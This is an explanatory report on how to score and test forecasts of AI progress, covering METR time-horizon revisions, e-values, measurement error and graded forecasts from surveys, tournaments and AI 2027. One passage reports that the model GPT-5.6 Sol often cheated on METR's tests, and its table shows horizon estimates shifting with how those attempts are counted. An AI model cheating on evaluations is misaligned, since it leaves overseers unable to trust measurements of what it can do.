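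A single very bad miss can also distort a comparison between forecasters. Under the log score, the narrow forecaster in the earlier example got −12.61 for one outcome, which would outweigh years of ordinary score differences. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (2026) adapts a related test to differences with infinite variance. It determines which results count as surprising by reanalysing smaller pieces of the record, but four or five AI outcomes are too few to divide usefully.

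When a forecast covers several dates, a tester can first average the penalties across those dates, so that each forecast path counts as one observation. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) does this with eight forecast lengths and 33 years of data. For inflation, a combination of methods did better in every version of the test, with p-values below 0.5%. A few dozen paths can therefore be enough when one method consistently does better. Jordà and Marcellino's version of the test compares forecasters on a squared path error that also accounts for correlations between dates.

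### Testing as results arrive

People check AI forecasts again whenever a new model comes out. But an ordinary significance test is valid only if the tester fixes the evaluation period in advance. Someone who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 5% will wrongly reject a good forecaster about 19% of the time.

E-values solve this problem. They work like a sceptic's bets against the forecaster. The sceptic starts with $1 and bets the whole balance each round, at odds that would be no better than fair if the forecaster were right. If the forecaster is right, the sceptic has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however often anyone checks.

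When the sceptic tests 80% coverage against 60%, each hit multiplies their money by 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, and each miss multiplies it by 0.4/0.2, or 2. Six misses in ten outcomes turn $1 into just over $20. A test fixed in advance at ten outcomes would have needed only five misses to reject 80% coverage, because it doesn't let the sceptic stop at any time. Against a forecaster with 60% coverage, the sceptic needs roughly 30 outcomes on average to reach $20, so the method doesn't solve the shortage of data.

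*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) applies the idea to the probability integral transform. In the paper's simulations, the e-values detected poor calibration about as well as existing tests that don't allow early stopping.

Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, use e-values to compare two forecasters. In a simple version, the bet against forecaster A is multiplied each round by:

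1 + λ × (A's penalty − B's penalty)

The sceptic chooses λ before the outcome and keeps it small enough that the result can't be negative. Under the Brier score, if A gives a crossing a 15% chance, B gives it 40% and λ is 3, the money is multiplied by 2.09 if there is a crossing and by 0.59 if there isn't.

This comparison works even if the difference between the forecasters changes over time. But reaching $20 is evidence only against the claim that A was at least as good as B in every round, so A might still be better on average. The method also requires a new forecast each round. If A published her whole path at the start, she would expect a second miss after the first, and the odds would no longer be fair. Overlapping forecasts need similar care because news can reveal how a pending bet will end.

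### When the answer key changes

All these tests assume that the tester knows the outcome. For AI time horizons, the outcome depends on which edition of METR's results the tester uses.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks. Its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes (55%), while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. A forecaster who had given GPT-5 a band of 100 to 200 minutes would have been right under the old task set but wrong under the new one. Only five of the 31 tasks in the new set that take at least eight hours had measured human times, and the times for the rest were estimated.

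Then, on 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its program, which had penalized steep success curves (METR, 2026). The penalty made the curves too shallow and the strongest models' 50% horizons too long. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at a 130-day doubling time.

A reasonable choice about which tasks to count can change an estimate more than the mistake did. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by less than 10%, but reduces Claude Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from a few machine learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on these tasks. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that the gap shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

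Other corrections go the opposite way. ErnestScribbler found that taking account of people's failed attempts at the tasks raises the horizons by 28–47%.

#### Cheating and the ceiling

METR (2026) published three estimates in June for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that often cheated in its tests:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
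| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of them a robust measurement. On the date of that report, the worked example's 80% band for the frontier was about 20 to 36 hours. For this model, that band would be too high under METR's standard method and too low under the other two.

Much of the table is also above 16 hours, where METR considers its results unreliable. A tester can still record "above 16 hours" as the outcome and score the probability each forecaster gave it. But forecasters who gave it 98% and 99.9% get almost identical scores, even if one expected 20 hours and the other 200.

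The longer tasks that METR added in November 2026 should help with future models, but they also create another version of the task set. A 2025 forecast of "METR's time horizon" that didn't specify a version could now be scored against results from the original tasks, the January set, the corrected January set or the November update.

#### Other measures

Whether a forecast about a capability index came true can also depend on which measurement is used. In its documentation for Haiku 5.5, Anthropic reported a 1.7-times acceleration in its index. According to Infobae, METR's figure was 1.9 because METR included newer, unreleased models. A forecast that progress would speed up by at least 1.8 times would be wrong by Anthropic's figure and right by METR's, and METR's 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains both figures.

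Scoring a forecast against a different data series can change the result even more. OpenAI estimated that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, far below METR's estimates for leading models. Naam uses data like this to object to METR's chart, but a forecaster who named METR's measure should be scored on it.

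The two series may agree better on growth than on levels. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March, and on four-to-eight-hour tasks it rose from 13% to 35%. Under the kind of success curve METR uses, these gains amount to roughly 1.5 to 2.3 doublings in seven months, close to METR's recent pace. But the agreement is fragile, because the 80% figures that Naam cites grew much more slowly.

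### What a tester can do about it

#### Fixing the edition in advance

A forecaster can state which METR edition will decide the outcome, on what date, and how it must treat cheating. She should also name a substitute in case METR stops producing it. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

But a fixed edition preserves its mistakes. If the forecast named the February 2026 figures, a forecaster who predicted the inflated horizons would beat one who was closer to the corrected ones. Economists have long had this problem because governments revise their statistics. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (2021) compares forecasts of the same quarter's economic growth made at different times. The later forecast should be more accurate because it uses more information, and in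 all 12 comparisons the latest edition of the data gave stronger evidence for this than the first edition. A sensible compromise is to base the official score on the named edition and publish a second score based on the latest one.

#### Scoring against an uncertain outcome

Measurement error makes calibrated forecasters look overconfident. The worked example's band for one year's growth implies a standard deviation of about 0.85 doublings, and METR's January interval for Claude Opus 4.5 implies a measurement error of about 0.54 doublings. If the errors are independent, a calibrated 80% band for the true level contains the measured level only 72% of the time. With an error as large as METR reported for Opus 4.6, coverage falls to 61%. A calibrated forecaster would then look almost the same as the forecaster with 60% coverage that the 29-outcome test is designed to catch.

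For a coverage test, the tester can widen the band to allow for measurement error. For scores, Ferro (2017) proposed a correction in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*. It adjusts the scoring rule so that, on average, a forecast gets the score it would have received against the true value. With squared error, this means subtracting the variance of the measurement error from the penalty. If the forecast was 3.0 doublings and the measurement was 4.0, the penalty is 1.0, and subtracting a variance of 0.54², or 0.29, leaves 0.71. A single adjusted penalty can be negative, because the correction is right only on average.

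The tester has to know the size of the measurement error, but METR's intervals don't include the uncertainty from how it treats cheating. METR also tests every model on mostly the same tasks, so the errors are correlated and don't cancel out over many models. Neither problem applies if the forecaster predicted METR's published number instead of the true ability, because her band should then already include the measurement error.

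#### Pooling many trends

A tester who can't wait 29 years could use 30 benchmarks in one year. But a breakthrough in training tends to raise scores on many benchmarks at once. If the hits on any two benchmarks have a correlation of ρ, then n benchmarks are worth this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If outcomes on different benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, 30 benchmarks provide about as much information as three independent outcomes, and adding more benchmarks can't raise that number above 3.3. With a correlation of 0.1, 30 benchmarks are equivalent to about eight independent outcomes. Pooling forecasts helps most when they cover several years as well as several subjects. But it tests how well a forecaster does in general, and she may do better or worse on the one trend that a decision depends on.

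#### Backtests

In a backtest, the tester gives a forecasting method only the data from before some past date, then compares its forecast with what happened. This can provide several outcomes immediately. But here too, the result can depend on what the tester counts as the correct answer, for example when projecting METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days forward from the first GPT-4 in March 2023 to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025.

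| Edition of METR's results | GPT-4 | Projected for GPT-5 | Measured for GPT-5 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | 5.4 minutes | 120 minutes | 138 minutes | 0.2 doublings |
| January 2026 tasks | 3.5 minutes | 78 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.5 doublings |

The method looks very good in the original edition but poor in the later one. The backtest is also unfair, because METR calculated the 196 days from data that include models released after March 2023. A forecaster at the time would have had only four leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

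Knowledge of later events can also leak into a backtest in less obvious ways, which are harder to remove. A researcher who designs a method today knows that growth continued and will tend to discard methods that would have missed it. People who forecast by judgement can't forget the past few years, so they can be tested only on forecasts they recorded at the time. Overlapping backtests also share errors, just as overlapping forecasts do. And a method that worked in every past year may still fail if AI begins to change the pace of its own development.

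## How past AI capability forecasts have scored

By November 2026, a few dozen published forecasts of AI progress had resolved. Most gave a median without a band, and graders have usually looked only at the median even when forecasters gave a band. The record is therefore fairly good evidence of whether forecasts were too high or too low, but much weaker evidence of whether their stated uncertainty was right.

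### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability each group assigned to the results AI later achieved. QuALITY, in the table, is a reading comprehension test.

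| What AI achieved | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The average log score over these four outcomes is −1.55 for the experts and −2.60 for the superforecasters. The product of the experts' four probabilities is about 65 times the product of the superforecasters' four.

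The Institute scored all the resolved questions and found that the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. This is partly because the experts expected more progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. For example, the experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

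Individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but didn't beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which simple algorithms predict well, so this result is weak evidence about forecasts of AI benchmarks.

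The forecast in Cotra's 2020 report on the computing power needed for transformative AI has not resolved, but one of its inputs can be checked. A retrospective by Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that she had assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year when the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at 30% a year and 243-fold at 200%. She had said she was least sure of this input.

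### A survey that asked for bands

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected powerful AI soon. They could add an 80% interval to each answer, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports how many of these intervals contained the outcome. This is the best public evidence on the coverage of AI forecasts.

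| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals that contained it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
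| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% of 111 |

On the five benchmarks, 557 of 684 intervals (81%) contained the outcome, almost exactly the rate the respondents claimed. But there were only five outcomes to test them against, because everyone who answered a given question was forecasting the same result. The OSWorld figure may also be out of date, since Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing its analysis.

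A median forecast can be accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel out. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best known FrontierMath score rose from 2% to about 24%. The median answer before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median answer afterwards was around 10% above it.

Revenue forecasts had the worst coverage, although revenue measures demand rather than capability. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used an old number for OpenAI, and the correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

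The survey's respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models in several areas. Their median probabilities were 60% for hacking, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for autonomous behaviour. All three ratings rose. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. A question about persuasion never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

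Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she concludes that she was somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores, except on FrontierMath, and that her revenue forecast of about $17 billion was far too low.

### A statistical forecast for early 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, published a method in February 2025 whose forecasts have now come due. It uses Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The method has two steps:

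- Elo rating = c × release date + d, fitted to the leading models
- benchmark score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × Elo rating + b)), fitted to all the models

The method forecasts a score by extending the straight line to a future date, then reading the score off the S-shaped curve. In backtests on 38 models and six older benchmarks, its typical error was 9.5 percentage points, the second lowest of six methods, whose errors ranged from 8.2 to 19.7 points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtests gave little evidence about a forecast a year ahead.

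A model's score also depends on the set-up around it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple tools and 62.2% with the best public set-up. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for simple and strong set-ups, except on RE-Bench, where they had no data from strong ones. The table compares the forecasts for strong set-ups, and the single RE-Bench forecast, with the best results Epoch AI recorded at the end of 2025.

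| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026 | Best result at end of 2025 | Forecast crossing date, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The forecast errors were 6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points on Cybench. This gives a root mean square error of about 12 points, a little worse than in the backtests. The survey's respondents made errors of similar size and in the same directions, so both benchmarks were apparently hard to predict, whether by survey or by statistical model.

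On RE-Bench, the respondents did much better than the method. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted it almost entirely to models built before developers began training AI to reason at length, and they warned that it might therefore be too conservative. The comparison is not quite fair, because the result of 1.13 came from only five of the seven tasks, and the forecast assumed little effort to get the best performance out of the model.

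The crossing-date forecasts had published quantiles, but the level forecasts did not. AI passed 1.0 on RE-Bench by the end of 2025, about a year before the median date but inside the 95% range. That range is 93 months wide, so its interval score is 93. For a 95% band, each month outside adds 2/0.05, or 40, to the score. A forecaster whose band ran only from January to December 2026 and missed by one month would have scored 11 + 40 = 51, and lower scores are better. The wide range contained the outcome but would have been little help to anyone planning a safeguard.

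No model had crossed either 90% threshold by the end of 2025. To determine when a later crossing happened, a scorer has to choose which results to count, because different sources can give the same model different scores. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), for example, tracks SWE-bench Verified up to July 2026 using original papers, copies of leaderboards and independent tests by Vals AI.

### Grading AI 2027

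*AI 2027* gave numbers but no bands, so a grader can ask only how fast reality has moved compared with the story.

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means on schedule. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. These were some of the results:

- The scenario had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The group counted 74.5% as the best real score, which is about a fifth of the predicted gain.
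- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than the scenario's leading company.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace of a central run of the group's April 2025 model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve it had published, which it had drawn wrongly.

The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the predictions. Averaging over categories gave between 58% and 66%. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them were about computing power. The group preferred averaging over categories because it cares more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies have.

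In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with 75% as their working figure. This doesn't necessarily mean progress sped up, because they had also removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been far behind. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

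Most of the scenario's authors had expected slower progress than the scenario showed, so a pace below 100% is roughly what they predicted. These percentages therefore don't measure the size of their forecasting error. Testing their uncertainty would require their April 2025 quantiles for each number, which they didn't publish.

The AI 2027 forecasters also graded themselves, though they released the underlying spreadsheet. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, rated their SWE-bench Verified forecast more favorably, calling it "remarkably close". It listed Claude Opus 4.1 at 80% in August 2025, while the forecasters had listed the same model at 74.5%.

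### Forecasts for 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presents LEAP as a way to get precise, falsifiable forecasts from 339 experts. Two of the panel's forecasts for 2026 already look low.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert said 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time and later sets may be harder, but the Institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more.

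A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. If the problems were equally difficult, a model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, so luck could explain the result, but that much luck would be unusual.

In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May, at 3 hours 6 minutes.

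The median expert expected log₂(3.4/1.5), or 1.18, doublings in about eight months, and METR's results showed 1.05 of them within 18 days. At a 130-day doubling time, the remaining 0.13 would take about 17 days. The outcome will very probably be above the median, but that is expected half the time. A 90% quantile would show how surprising the result is, but the Institute's post doesn't give one for this question.

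#### A band that may never resolve

Cotra's January forecast for the 50% time horizon does have quantiles, with a 60% band of 15 to 40 hours. In February Cotra called her software forecasts much too conservative, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Her band is log₂(40/15), or 1.4, doublings wide. For a 60% band, each doubling outside costs 2/0.4, or 5, so:

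- if the year ends between 15 and 40 hours, the interval score is 1.4
- if it ends at 100 hours, as she later guessed it might, the score is 1.4 + 5 × log₂(100/40), or 8.0

METR's original tasks can't distinguish these cases, because of their 16-hour limit.

Prediction markets have the same difficulty. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025), a small play-money market, gave a full distribution when the best known horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its median was just under 12 hours, and it gave about a 30% chance to 16 hours or more. METR later put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which falls in that range if the preview counts as a release. The market's 80% band ended just above 24 hours, and METR's figure is only a lower bound, so it doesn't show whether the outcome fell inside the band.

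A comment on the Manifold market describes an informal poll that asked 10 to 12 METR staff about the end of 2026. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the time horizon would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32 hours, provided METR still reported a comparable measure. They put the chance of a clear answer at around 60%.

Cotra's median forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index is 169 at the end of 2026, which should be easier to check. Lifland and colleagues put the index at 161 in August and growing by about 15 points a year, so her forecast looks close. The margin for error is small, though, since Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* gives o3-pro, for example, a 90% interval of 146 to 151.

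In another forecast that is still open, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028. The best model's Brier score was 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, and AI was improving by 0.016 a year, so closing the 0.020 gap would take 1.25 years. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, still places AI ahead of the public but behind the best human forecasters.

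### Why Metaculus's dates moved later

Metaculus, a forecasting website, publishes the combined forecasts of its users. On one resolved question about MMLU scores, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset*, the combined forecast's 25% and 75% quantiles were 85.6 and 87.9, and the result was 86.4. Because the result was inside this 50% band, the interval score is the band's width, 2.3. This looks far better than the 2022 tournament's result on the same benchmark, but Metaculus users can update their forecasts as news arrives, while the tournament's forecasts were years old when they resolved.

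Metaculus's median forecasts for the arrival of artificial general intelligence moved later between 2025 and 2026, even though AI had done better on many benchmarks than forecasters had predicted. The later forecasts could still be reasonable for several reasons.

A forecast's median can move later simply because time has passed. The invented forecast from the start had a median of 2030 and gave a 30% chance to 2027 and 2028 together. If the milestone hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, the forecaster removes that 30% and scales up the rest, which moves the median to 2032. She has learned only that the milestone didn't arrive by then, which her original forecast gave a 70% chance.

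Forecasters may also decide that general intelligence requires more than they thought. Suppose a forecaster assumed that it would arrive when models reached a 167-hour time horizon. Over the next year, the horizon grows by one doubling more than she expected, but she comes to believe that the requirement is 2,000 hours, which is 3.6 doublings above 167. Subtracting the extra doubling leaves 2.6, so at 130 days per doubling her forecast moves about 11 months later despite the faster progress. High benchmark scores can even cause such a change if the models still can't do the jobs that the benchmark was supposed to represent.

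The 2022 benchmark forecasts were too low, but in 2025 both the AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified that were too high. Someone who had expected even more progress in 2025 had a good reason to move their forecast dates later.

Whether a revision improved a forecast is only known once the question resolves. Moving the median from 2030 to 2032 makes it less accurate if the milestone arrives in 2029, but more accurate if it arrives in 2035. A series of revisions can still reveal a fault before then. A good forecaster's probability that the milestone will arrive by a fixed date, such as 2030, should rise as much as it falls on average, so if it falls a little every month for years, the forecaster is probably updating too slowly. The median date isn't a fair test of this because it tends to move later as time passes without the milestone arriving.

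Some forecast revisions reflect new measurements of old models. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their timelines, citing METR's switch to a new task set as one reason.

### Too narrow, misplaced or both

Outcomes should miss on both sides when forecast bands are only too narrow, but mostly on one side when the bands are misplaced. The 2022 tournament fits the second pattern. If each probability in its table was the chance of AI doing at least that well, and each forecast followed a bell curve, the outcomes were 1.3, 1.5, 0.8 and 2.0 standard deviations above the superforecasters' medians, an average of 1.4. They averaged 0.7 standard deviations above the experts' medians. The spread around those averages was only about half a standard deviation, so moving the forecasts up without widening them would have fixed most of the problem.

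However, all four outcomes depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. A forecaster who was suitably uncertain about the overall pace of AI would have given wider bands on every question, and the results would have looked less surprising. With only one history, we can't tell from the record whether the bands were in the wrong place or were too narrow because they ignored this shared uncertainty.

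Near-term forecasts did better in the 2025 survey. Its median benchmark forecasts were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and its bands had about the right coverage overall. Coverage was poor on Cybench and revenue, where most respondents' medians were wrong in the same direction. On this evidence, forecasts made a year ahead have had bands of reasonable width but some inaccurate medians, while forecasts made several years ahead were clearly too low.

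Selection effects limit both conclusions. Only 35–40% of the people who answered each question in the 2025 survey gave a valid interval, and they may have been the most careful respondents. The Forecasting Research Institute's posts describe highlights from a panel that answers new questions every month, and a benchmark result far above the median forecast makes a better highlight than other results. Even if forecasts on 30 independent questions were perfectly calibrated, there would be an 82% chance of at least two outcomes exceeding their 90% quantiles, so two large underestimates aren't enough to show that the panel's forecasts are too low overall.

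People who made bad forecasts privately also have little reason to publish them. Cotra and the AI Futures Project graded forecasts they had recorded before the outcomes, including ones that made them look bad, but they are a small and unusual group. Scoring all the quantiles of every resolved LEAP question, even when the result was uninteresting, would give a fairer sample.
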